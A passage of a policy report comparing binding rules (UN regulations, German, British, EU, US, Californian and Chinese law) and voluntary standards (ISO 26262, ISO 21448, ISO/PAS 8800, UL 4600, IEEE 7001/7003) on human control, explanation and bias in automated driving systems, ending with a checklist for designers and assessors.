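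Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety case as a structured argument, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might claim that its car can avoid a child who runs out between parked vehicles, base the argument on detection range and stopping distance, and support it with simulations, track tests and road data. Under Regulation 185, the approval authority reviews the case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Consumer Reports fears that safety cases there could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless NHTSA provides for independent assessment.

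In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific assessment provision, as well as assessments with no corresponding requirement. An assessor who works only from the assessment chapter could miss a requirement.

### The competent and careful driver

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft UNECE guidance treats this driver as a general concept and says manufacturers should explain how they define and apply it, allowing for national differences. The draft doesn't presume that any one approach is better. Consumer Reports objects that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria that a regulator can check.

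UN Regulation 157, the older rule for level 3 lane keeping, shows that a binding rule can set numerical standards. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, such a driver covers 19 metres before the brakes come on. An authority can compare a car with these figures, even if it disputes them. City driving has far more kinds of hazard than motorway driving, though, and a rule with a model for each would be very long.

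An overall benchmark can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a careful driver would hit two people in every million encounters, whatever their age, while a fleet hits one adult per million encounters with adults and three children per million encounters with children. If children account for 5 percent of encounters, the fleet hits an average of 1.1 people per million encounters and beats the benchmark, even though it puts children at 50 percent more risk than the careful driver would. The safety case would show this only if the manufacturer broke down its results by age.

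A regulator could ask for that breakdown in a detection test. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59 percent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would, and another 20 percent somewhat supported it.

### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers have to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operational design domain among the reportable events. The annual data include distance travelled and operating hours, as Holzer also mentions in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, so an authority can calculate rates as well as counts.

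Learning from crashes is slow because they are rare, so the European Commission has been testing earlier warning signs. Using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving, it found that distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both are useful measures of how vehicles follow each other, but showing whether a fleet leaves some pedestrians less room than others would require a similar measure for pedestrians.

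### Duties towards users

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the framework separates features that need a "fallback user", who takes over on request, from features that don't. When a feature needs a fallback user, the car has to give timely, understandable warnings and check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user doesn't respond, the car has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a safe stop or similar state. In a vehicle with no driver's seat, passengers must at least be able to request a stop.

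ADS vehicles also have to support remote termination, which lets the company or authority switch the feature off and keep it off until someone restores authorisation. This would be valuable after a fault like Waymo's with school buses, because it can stop a whole fleet from repeating a mistake.

One example of a safeguard against misuse, according to Inside Global Tech, is disabling the manual controls while the ADS is driving. Under the framework of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, removing a person's power to intervene is acceptable only if the law also relieves that person of responsibility for the driving.

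In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the handover, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. At present, the text doesn't clearly define when a handover that the car initiates begins, and one could misread it as obliging the car to hand over whenever the user asks. Under the proposals:

- A person would have to be physically able to reach the controls, look at the relevant parts of the scene and respond appropriately before the car treated her as engaged.
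- The car would reduce its own steering and braking gradually, and could take control back if she drove unsafely.
- Films and other activities that the car offers only during automated driving would stop when the handover began.
- If the handover failed, the car would promptly tell her so and give the reason.

These changes address problems seen in the Tesla interviews and the Delft simulator, particularly mode confusion and abrupt transfers of control. The last change would also create a small duty to explain.

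GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a draft under which an ADS also needs strategies to detect and respond to police and other road-safety agents, who may use lights, sirens, speech or written signs. A manufacturer may rely partly on remote staff for this, or let the officer drive. This is one of the framework's clearest links to tracking, because the car has to change its behaviour when someone with authority has a reason for it to.

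The rules for remote staff are still largely unfinished. Britain has proposed common definitions for remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, and has suggested possible new requirements for what the ADS does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Designers who have planned for a citywide power cut should already have decided what the ADS does without that support.

### Explanation, artificial intelligence and unequal risk

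The summaries by NHTSA (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), UN News, Sandhu and colleagues, and Gardner (*UN Automated Driving Regulation*, 2026) list recording, a safety case and incident reports as requirements, all of which could help an investigator explain a crash. They do not use the phrase "meaningful human control", or list any duty to explain a decision to an injured person or to compare safety between groups, such as children and adults. A summary can omit a clause, so an applicant should check the full text before assuming that it contains none of these.

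Sandhu and colleagues identify one firm limit on artificial intelligence in the framework, which assumes that the software won't learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. This excludes the kind of machine that worried Matthias, but a neural network can still be impossible to explain after it has stopped learning.

Japan raised that problem in October 2026 in a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on end-to-end systems. The paper describes concerns that these systems' decision-making is opaque, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the root cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan proposed to identify the issues and discuss possible requirements specific to these systems before considering amendments. The countries that wrote the framework had therefore only begun to consider explainability for end-to-end systems, which need it most.

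The Netherlands has suggested a different approach, an "AI management system" that would regulate a company's procedures for data, model development, testing and changes. This would save a great deal of work by avoiding special tests for each AI product and renewed approval for each model update. But an update introduced Waymo's trouble with school buses, so the procedure for approving changes would have to be strict. A requirement for results for different groups would also fit well in the data procedures.

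It is also unsettled who is responsible for an ADS that one company builds and another installs. A British paper on approving the ADS separately from the vehicle lists unclear legal responsibility and withheld information as possible problems. If the supplier understands the software but the carmaker takes responsibility for it, the tracing condition may again not be met.

None of this will change quickly. UNECE's working party sent the guidance to the forum in November 2026 for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Under the mandate for amending the two regulations, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate drafts are expected by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

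### Who counts as the driver

Technical approval doesn't settle who takes on a driver's legal duties. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Article 34 bis, an amendment in force since July 2022, treats the requirement to have a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation.

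The Convention's amendment has effect only in the country whose rules the car meets, so a car that can lawfully operate without a driver in one country may not be allowed to do so across the border. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 UNECE's working party adopted amendments to UN Regulation 157 that clarify when a lane-keeping system may operate across several territories. The amended Convention also doesn't specify who replaces the driver, and countries have made different choices about this.

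At level 2, the driver keeps every driving duty. UN Regulation 171, which covers these systems, is based on the principle that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor the road and the system (EUR-Lex). McGee accepted that he was responsible, but he still reached for his phone.

UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 automated driving on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between directions of traffic. The driver may do something else while the system drives at speeds up to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is seated with the belt fastened and detect recent signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. The driver can override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. These are definite requirements for control, but whether the driver is to blame if the car hits something before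 she takes over depends on national law.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has different rules for level 3 and level 4. Under its Road Traffic Act, a person who activates a level 3 system is still the driver. She may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over when the system issues a request or when circumstances make the need obvious. The second condition is demanding because a court will decide afterwards whether the need was obvious.

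For level 4, Germany's 2021 amendments created the technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle may drive only in an approved operating area. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must reach a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. Suryana's planner would decide such a case using a weight chosen in advance, whereas German law leaves the decision to a person with time to think, which means that more cars stop.

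The Act also requires the car to check the supervisor's instructions. If a manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the car must refuse it and put itself in a safe state. This safeguard, like the one American companies describe, might not have stopped the car from passing the bus on East Oltorf Street.

Germany explicitly prohibits one kind of discrimination by automated cars. If a car can't avoid endangering one person or another, its software may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore could not program a car to spare the young at the expense of the old. But a car that detects children late could still fully comply, because late detection doesn't involve weighing lives. Late detection is likely to affect far more people than these dilemmas.

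### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves more of the responsibility to a company. It requires each authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, which answers for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle qualifies only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately, so a company can't get a level 2 system authorised by calling it self-driving.

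Some vehicles will have a user-in-charge, a person who is in a position to take over but isn't driving. This person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but keeps duties such as insuring it and becomes responsible for the driving once the time allowed for a handover has passed. Vehicles without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove what went wrong inside a neural network.

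This fits the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility better than the German rule for level 3, because the person who isn't driving isn't held responsible for the driving. The Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold or falsify relevant safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. Cruise's meetings with regulators show why both provisions matter.

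The required level of safety depends on a statement of safety principles that ministers must prepare. Under the Act, the principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025. In July 2026, Gardner still described secondary legislation and guidance under the Act as work to come. The statement would be a good place to set a minimum level of safety for every group of road users, because the Act's overall aim has the same weakness as the UN benchmark. The Act is more specific about access. Before granting a permit for an automated passenger service, the authority must consider what people would learn from the service about designing for older and disabled passengers.

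### How the EU AI Act reaches cars

The EU already approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to EUR-Lex, the Commission amended it in March 2026. Like German law, the regulation forbids software from weighing lives by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash. It also forbids prioritizing occupants' lives over those of people outside the vehicle. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval law.

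The EU AI Act of 2024 is stricter on all three subjects, but Article 2 excludes AI in products covered by vehicle-approval law from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new approval rules for AI used as a safety component. Until it does, those requirements don't bind carmakers.

Three of them would add a good deal:

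- Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative, and requires developers to look for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination. A manufacturer would have to find out whether its data contained enough children and wheelchair users.
- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. A robotaxi operator would benefit, but the article gives passengers and crash victims nothing.
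- Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to rely on it too much and being able to stop it.

Article 14 needs the most adaptation, because nobody can oversee a driverless car's emergency braking as it happens. A sensible approval rule would apply the article to decisions people have time to make, such as whether to keep the fleet running after a fault. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers other kinds of high-risk decision, such as those on credit or employment, but not a car's manoeuvres.

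The Act also allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions. But this permission is one of the rules that don't apply directly to cars, so a manufacturer that wants to label pedestrians by ethnicity will probably need a basis in general data-protection law.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products and replaces August 2027. The delay matters less to carmakers than to most companies because the approval rules they were waiting for had no deadline, but it gives the Commission less reason to hurry.

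### The United States and China

As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for ADS, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Some of those standards assume a human driver, and the agency is revising them one at a time. For example, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) concerns a standard on gear selection, and comments on it closed in April.

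The main federal duty specific to automation is to report crashes. Under a standing order from NHTSA, companies must report crashes that meet certain criteria within five days, whether the vehicle had an ADS or a level 2 system. They must report other ADS crashes monthly. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027. The possible chapters include remote assistance, safety cases, user interfaces and accessible design, but none of the chapter titles includes explanation or bias.

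The United States helped write the global regulation and now has to consider whether to adopt it. According to NHTSA's notice, each party should start a process to adopt all or part of the text, and notify the forum if it finds that it can't.

In California, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put automated vehicles on public roads, and a robotaxi company needs another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) kept the permit system and defined a "fallback-ready user". The DMV then made further changes, accepting comments on the last of them until 5 February 2026, and explained the revised rules in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

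A separate California law, Assembly Bill 1777, applies from July 2026. It lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. It also requires an emergency telephone line and a way to direct cars out of an area, similar to what Congressman Mullin has proposed nationally. Since 2020, the Public Utilities Commission has required robotaxi companies to report on wheelchair-accessible rides and service to disadvantaged communities. Those reports can reveal unequal access, but they don't measure whether the cars detect everyone equally well.

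According to UNECE, China told its working party in January 2026 that the planned Chinese rule follows the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. China already has a mandatory standard for recorders in automated vehicles, and in 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems. Detailed national provisions could give Chinese regulators the firm pass marks that the UN text lacks, but they also weaken the case for calling the framework a single global standard.

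### The rules compared

In this table, a rule is explicit if it imposes a duty on the subject itself and implied if another duty, such as keeping records, serves the same purpose.

| Rule | Human control | Explanation | Non-discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework of 2026 | Explicit: handover, stop requests, remote termination | Implied: safety case, records | Absent from the published summaries |
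| UN Regulation 157 | Explicit: override and takeover | Implied: records | Absent |
| Vienna Convention | Explicit for drivers; national rules decide for an ADS | Absent | Absent |
| Germany, level 4 | Explicit: technical supervisor | Implied: data for the supervisor | Explicit, but only for unavoidable crashes |
| Britain | Explicit: user-in-charge or licensed operator | Implied: safety information, inspectors | Explicit on access; safety principles pending |
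| EU approval rules | Explicit: roles of operators and passengers | Implied: documents and records | Explicit, but only for unavoidable crashes |
| EU AI Act | Explicit, through future approval rules | Explicit, through future approval rules | Explicit, through future approval rules |
| US federal rules | Absent for ADS | Implied: crash reports | Absent |
| California | Explicit: permits, emergency contact | Implied: reports | Implied: data on access |
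| China's planned rule | Explicit if it keeps the UN provisions | Implied if it keeps the UN provisions | Absent from the UN summaries; national additions may differ |

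## What voluntary standards and ethical guidelines add

Voluntary standards and ethical guidelines address some of the issues that binding rules leave open, especially explanation and unequal risk. No authority will fine a manufacturer just for ignoring them, but the manufacturer may still have to justify that choice.

The UN framework requires a manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its car is free of unreasonable risk, but leaves it much of the choice over evidence. A recognised voluntary standard gives that argument a structure assessors already know, and they will probably ask a manufacturer that departs from it to explain why. Buyers can also write a standard into a contract. For example, a city hiring a driverless shuttle service could require a certain level of transparency towards passengers and end the contract if the operator failed to provide it.

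In American courts, following an industry standard is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla relied on the SAE levels to argue that the driver of a level 2 car decides where to use the system, but the jury still found the company partly responsible. Legislators can also make a voluntary document binding by citing it, as California did when it used the SAE levels to define which vehicles count as autonomous.

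### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller that stops working. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which is still current but listed for revision, requires a hazard analysis. The manufacturer rates each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, which is people's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Suppose a fault could kill someone and could occur in everyday driving. If at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, the fault is rated ASIL B, the second-lowest of four safety integrity levels. If fewer than 90 percent could, it is rated ASIL D, the highest level, and the manufacturer has to develop the component much more rigorously.

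*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the controllability rating can't apply directly to a level 4 car, which has no driver to react. It quotes the definition as covering the reactions "of the driver", but according to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, the 2018 wording covers "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. A manufacturer could therefore rely on a pedestrian to get out of the way. An assessor should check what kind of pedestrian the manufacturer assumed, because a small child or a wheelchair user may not be able to do so.

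Shinde and colleagues propose two additional measures. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do before they have to commit to a response. Transferability is the car's ability to hand over to its own backup system and reach a safe state in time, rated from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable fallback). They compare the class claimed for a design with the class the evidence supports in a particular place. For example, a company might claim T1 for a robotaxi designed to pull onto the shoulder, but the car might manage only T2 on a bridge, where it has to stop in its lane. The company would then have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the car off bridges.

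The paper's proposed measures, which are not part of ISO 26262, also require a lower confidence limit for the success rate, because a perfect record can come from a small test. If a car completes 300 safe stops out of 300, an assessor can be 95 percent confident only that it succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. Three of the paper's six authors work at the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics.

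### Performance limits and artificial intelligence

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, because a car's specification was inadequate or its sensors and software don't perform well enough. Uber's assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks was an inadequate specification, and a detector that misses children at dusk performs inadequately. The manufacturer has to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, so an assessor concerned about bias can ask whether it did so separately for children and wheelchair users. The current edition dates from 2022, and ISO began work on a new draft in July 2026.

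The draft's scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. How a company separates the two affects how much it does for drivers like McGee. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, so Tesla could hardly have called his inattention unforeseeable. The scope also includes remote assistance that can lead to a hazard, so an operator using the draft should analyse what happens when a remote assistant wrongly answers "No" to a question about a school bus.

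ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. Priyadershi and colleagues, who based their 2026 rubric partly on this document, note that its Annex D treats explainability as a safety-related property. But the annex is labelled "informative", so it gives guidance but adds no requirements. Clause 13.3 is the stronger basis for demanding an explanation, because it requires a safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies that could lead to unsafe behaviour, and a plausible sentence from a language model would not meet that requirement.

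Clause 11, on data, is the part relevant to bias. Priyadershi and colleagues connect it with completeness and representativeness. An assessor can use it to ask whether the training images include enough children, although a company might read it as mainly about weather and lighting. ISO mentions its technical report on bias in AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 24027, only as a source of additional guidance.

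According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into testable targets for the AI, which is not the case at level 3. Without such targets, nobody can decide whether a 2 percent miss rate is good enough. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the part of AI safety closest to tracking.

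### The safety case as a whole

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole life of a level 3 or 4 system, from defining what the feature does to managing crashes. It replaced the technical report ISO/TR 4804. Its most useful contribution to human control is its attention to people and organisations outside the car. A designer could use its example solutions for training users, instructing first responders and organising a robotaxi service to specify what remote staff must know. None of its clause headings mentions explanation or bias. It also exempts systems that were in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, including many of today's robotaxis.

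UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, also centres on the safety case, but it was written for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Shinde and colleagues describe it as non-prescriptive and say it emphasises evidence about fallback performance and transparency. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares standards and marks UL 4600 as covering explainability, but leaves that entry blank for ISO/PAS 8800. The blank probably understates what ISO/PAS 8800 covers, given its Annex D. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, which would help address the worry that American safety cases will become unreviewed promises.

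### Grading a robotaxi's transparency

IEEE 7001, published by the engineering association IEEE, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table shows how the levels for users apply to a robotaxi passenger.

| Level | What the passenger gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The car stops without comment |
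| 1 | Information on how the car behaves | A help page describes common reasons for stopping |
| 2 | Interactive practice | A simulated ride lets her try the stop and help buttons |
| 3 | An explanation of the car's latest action, on request | "I stopped because the lane ahead is closed" |
| 4 | An explanation of what the car would do in a given situation, on request | She asks how it would respond to an ambulance |
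| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to her needs | It explains more to a nervous newcomer than to a regular passenger |

Suppose the robotaxi has a help page and a button marked "Why have we stopped?", but no practice mode. It offers what level 3 describes but not level 2, so an assessor should record each function as well as any overall grade. A higher level isn't always a better design, because Hamid and colleagues found that constant commentary can annoy passengers.

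The standard defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. But a company can honestly believe an explanation that is wrong. The explanation button could work every time and still give a false reason, so the assessor also needs to test whether its explanations match the actual causes of the system's behaviour.

IEEE 7003, completed in 2024, sets out a process for dealing with algorithmic bias. Developers identify who could be affected, examine how the data represents them, assess the risks and keep checking as conditions change. They record all this in a "bias profile". An assessor can fail a company that never considered wheelchair users. If the company considered them, measured a large gap in performance and accepted it, the assessor can fail it only if somebody has set a limit on that gap.

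ISO 39003, published in 2023, gives guidance on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles. It covers what designers should consider but does not specify which decisions the vehicle should make, so a company could follow it and still build a car that passes cyclists too closely.

### What the ethical guidelines recommend

An ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules in 2017. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by 14 independent experts for the European Commission, made 20 recommendations. Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, then led a committee of researchers and industry experts whose advice appears in *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021).

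The German rules on control are the most concrete. Designers should make abrupt handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary, and in an emergency the car should reach a safe condition without human help. The AI4People committee advises that, up to level 3, the driver should be able to override the car at any time. At level 4, an override should not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, so it might take effect only after a delay. At level 5, the committee considers an override unnecessary.

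A delay would help when a passenger panics, but not when she sees a pedestrian the car has missed, since a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds. The committee's advice on drunk drivers is weaker still. It suggests limiting the override, requiring confirmation first, and asking drivers before the trip whether they have been drinking, but a drunk driver can lie and press the confirmation button. The committee sensibly asks each company to document why its handover time is long enough, rather than setting one time for everyone.

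On fairness, Bonnefon and colleagues say in Recommendation 1 that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from a suitable benchmark of conventional driving. This applies to every new model and software update. A company could not offset extra risk to cyclists by lowering the average risk across all road users. However, the examples of categories are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers, so a fleet that protected adult pedestrians well but children badly might still meet the requirement.

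Recommendation 5 goes further and allows cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists account for 4 percent of the time people spend on the road but 12 percent of deaths, a car might give them more space, as long as total harm to other road users doesn't rise. The experts say young children and wheelchair users may need similar caution. But they make this conditional on the car detecting the group reliably, so the people whom detectors miss most are the least likely to benefit. Slowing down wherever children are likely to be would avoid this problem.

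Recommendation 11 covers discrimination in service, such as unfair prices or refused rides at busy times. Recommendation 12 calls for independent bodies, including consumer or user representatives, to audit the algorithms. The AI4People committee wants companies to test their systems for differences by skin tone, gender and age, and to train them on data from where they will operate.

Recommendation 14 calls for explanations that people can understand and use to contest a decision. The experts call counterfactual explanations a "safe and easy" way to investigate a car's behaviour. These explanations are easy to understand but not always enough to establish a cause, as the 2026 rubric shows. Recommendation 18 adds a duty to explain. Someone should be able to account for each of the system's actions by referring to the choices of at least one person involved in its design, control or use, even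 if that person isn't to blame.

The remaining recommendations on responsibility are meant to ensure that such a person exists. Recommendation 16 proposes a shared map of everyone's obligations, and Recommendation 17 proposes a culture that rewards people for taking them seriously. Recommendation 19 requires at least one person with enough power, knowledge and moral awareness to answer for the system. This is close to the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio helped to write both. Adding power improves on that condition, since an engineer who understands a fault but can't stop the fleet shouldn't take the blame for it. The experts also warn against scapegoating drivers after a split-second handover. Recommendation 20 would compensate victims fairly, if necessary without proof of fault.

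### Which recommendations reached binding law

The table compares the main recommendations with the laws described in the previous section. The same experts and officials often contribute to both guidelines and laws, so a law that resembles a guideline was not necessarily based on it.

| Recommendation | Binding counterpart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Don't choose victims by personal characteristics (German commission) | German law of 2021; EU approval rules of 2022 | Adopted |
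| Avoid abrupt handovers and stop safely without help (German commission) | UN Regulation 157 | Adopted for lane keeping |
| Let the driver override up to level 3 (AI4People) | UN Regulation 157 | Adopted for lane keeping |
| Compensate victims without first settling fault (European 20) | Britain's 2018 insurance law, which predates the report | Adopted in some countries |
| Make one informed person answerable (European 19) | German technical supervisor; British authorised company | Partly adopted |
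| Audit algorithms for bias (European 12, AI4People) | EU AI Act, through future approval rules | Pending |
| Explain decisions to those affected (European 14 and 18) | None for a car's manoeuvres | Not adopted |
| Leave no category of road user worse off (European 1) | None in the published UN summaries | Not adopted |

Legislators adopted the ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics but not the protection of each category of road user. The ban is easy to write and requires little of manufacturers, because cars rarely have to choose whom to hit. To protect every category, manufacturers would have to collect data on each one and possibly slow their cars down.

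### Vague principles and ageing tests

Critics complain that voluntary guidelines are too vague for anyone to violate. In *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022) support the European recommendations but think engineers need more specific tools to apply them. For example, the principle of personal autonomy could justify keeping a steering wheel so that people can drive themselves, or removing it so that they can spend the trip on something else. The researchers suggest starting with a single function, such as a speed limiter, and asking which recommendations affect its design. They acknowledge that this approach could miss problems that arise when functions interact.

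Defenders of flexible standards reply that detailed tests would soon be out of date. ISO states in ISO/PAS 8800 that AI is changing too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. Its revisions support this. ISO listed the document for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it, and listed ISO/TS 5083 for revision within eight months of publication.

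The reply is convincing for tests of a particular technology, since a rule about heat maps would be of little use for a car that gives its explanations in sentences. It is much less convincing for tests of what the car does. A car has to stop in time for a child whatever type of neural network it uses, so a rule that it must detect her from beyond its stopping distance could last for decades. Regulators should therefore specify the outcome and leave the method open. Until they do, an assessor can ask the manufacturer to write down its own pass mark before testing, so that even a vague clause leads to a test the car can fail.

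### A checklist for designers and assessors

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier decisions. For example, if a company measures how unequal the risks are before it sets limits on that inequality, it will be tempted to choose limits it already meets.

| Step | What to produce | What to cite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the feature | Where it may drive, and whom it could harm | ISO/TS 5083, 6.1 |
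| 2. Set acceptable risk | An overall limit and one for each group of road users | ISO/TS 5083, 6.2; European 1 and 5 |
| 3. Assign responsibility | A named person with the knowledge and power to act on each major risk | European 16 and 19 |
| 4. Rate malfunctions | Ratings that don't rely on an absent driver or an agile pedestrian | ISO 26262-3, clause 6 |
| 5. Find performance limits | Triggering conditions, foreseeable misuse and remote staff's errors | ISO 21448, clauses 6 and 7 |
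| 6. Check the data | Numbers of people from each group, and plans to fill gaps | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11; IEEE 7003 |
| 7. Design human control | Overrides, handover times and safe stops, with reasons | German rules 17 and 19; AI4People on human agency |
| 8. Specify explanations | A recipient, a purpose and a test for each | IEEE 7001; European 14 |
| 9. Test causes | Evidence that removing a stated cause changes the behaviour | ISO/PAS 8800, 13.3 |
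| 10. Test for bias | Miss rates, detection distances and collision risk by group | IEEE 7003; European 12; AI4People on fairness |
| 11. Prepare people | Training for users and remote staff, and instructions for first responders | ISO/TS 5083, 7.2 |
| 12. Assemble the safety case | Claims, evidence and an independent assessment | ISO/TS 5083, 5.5; ISO/PAS 8800, clause 8; UL 4600 |
| 13. Monitor and update | Field data, approval of each update and an explanation of each crash | ISO/TS 5083, 9.2; ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14; European 18 |
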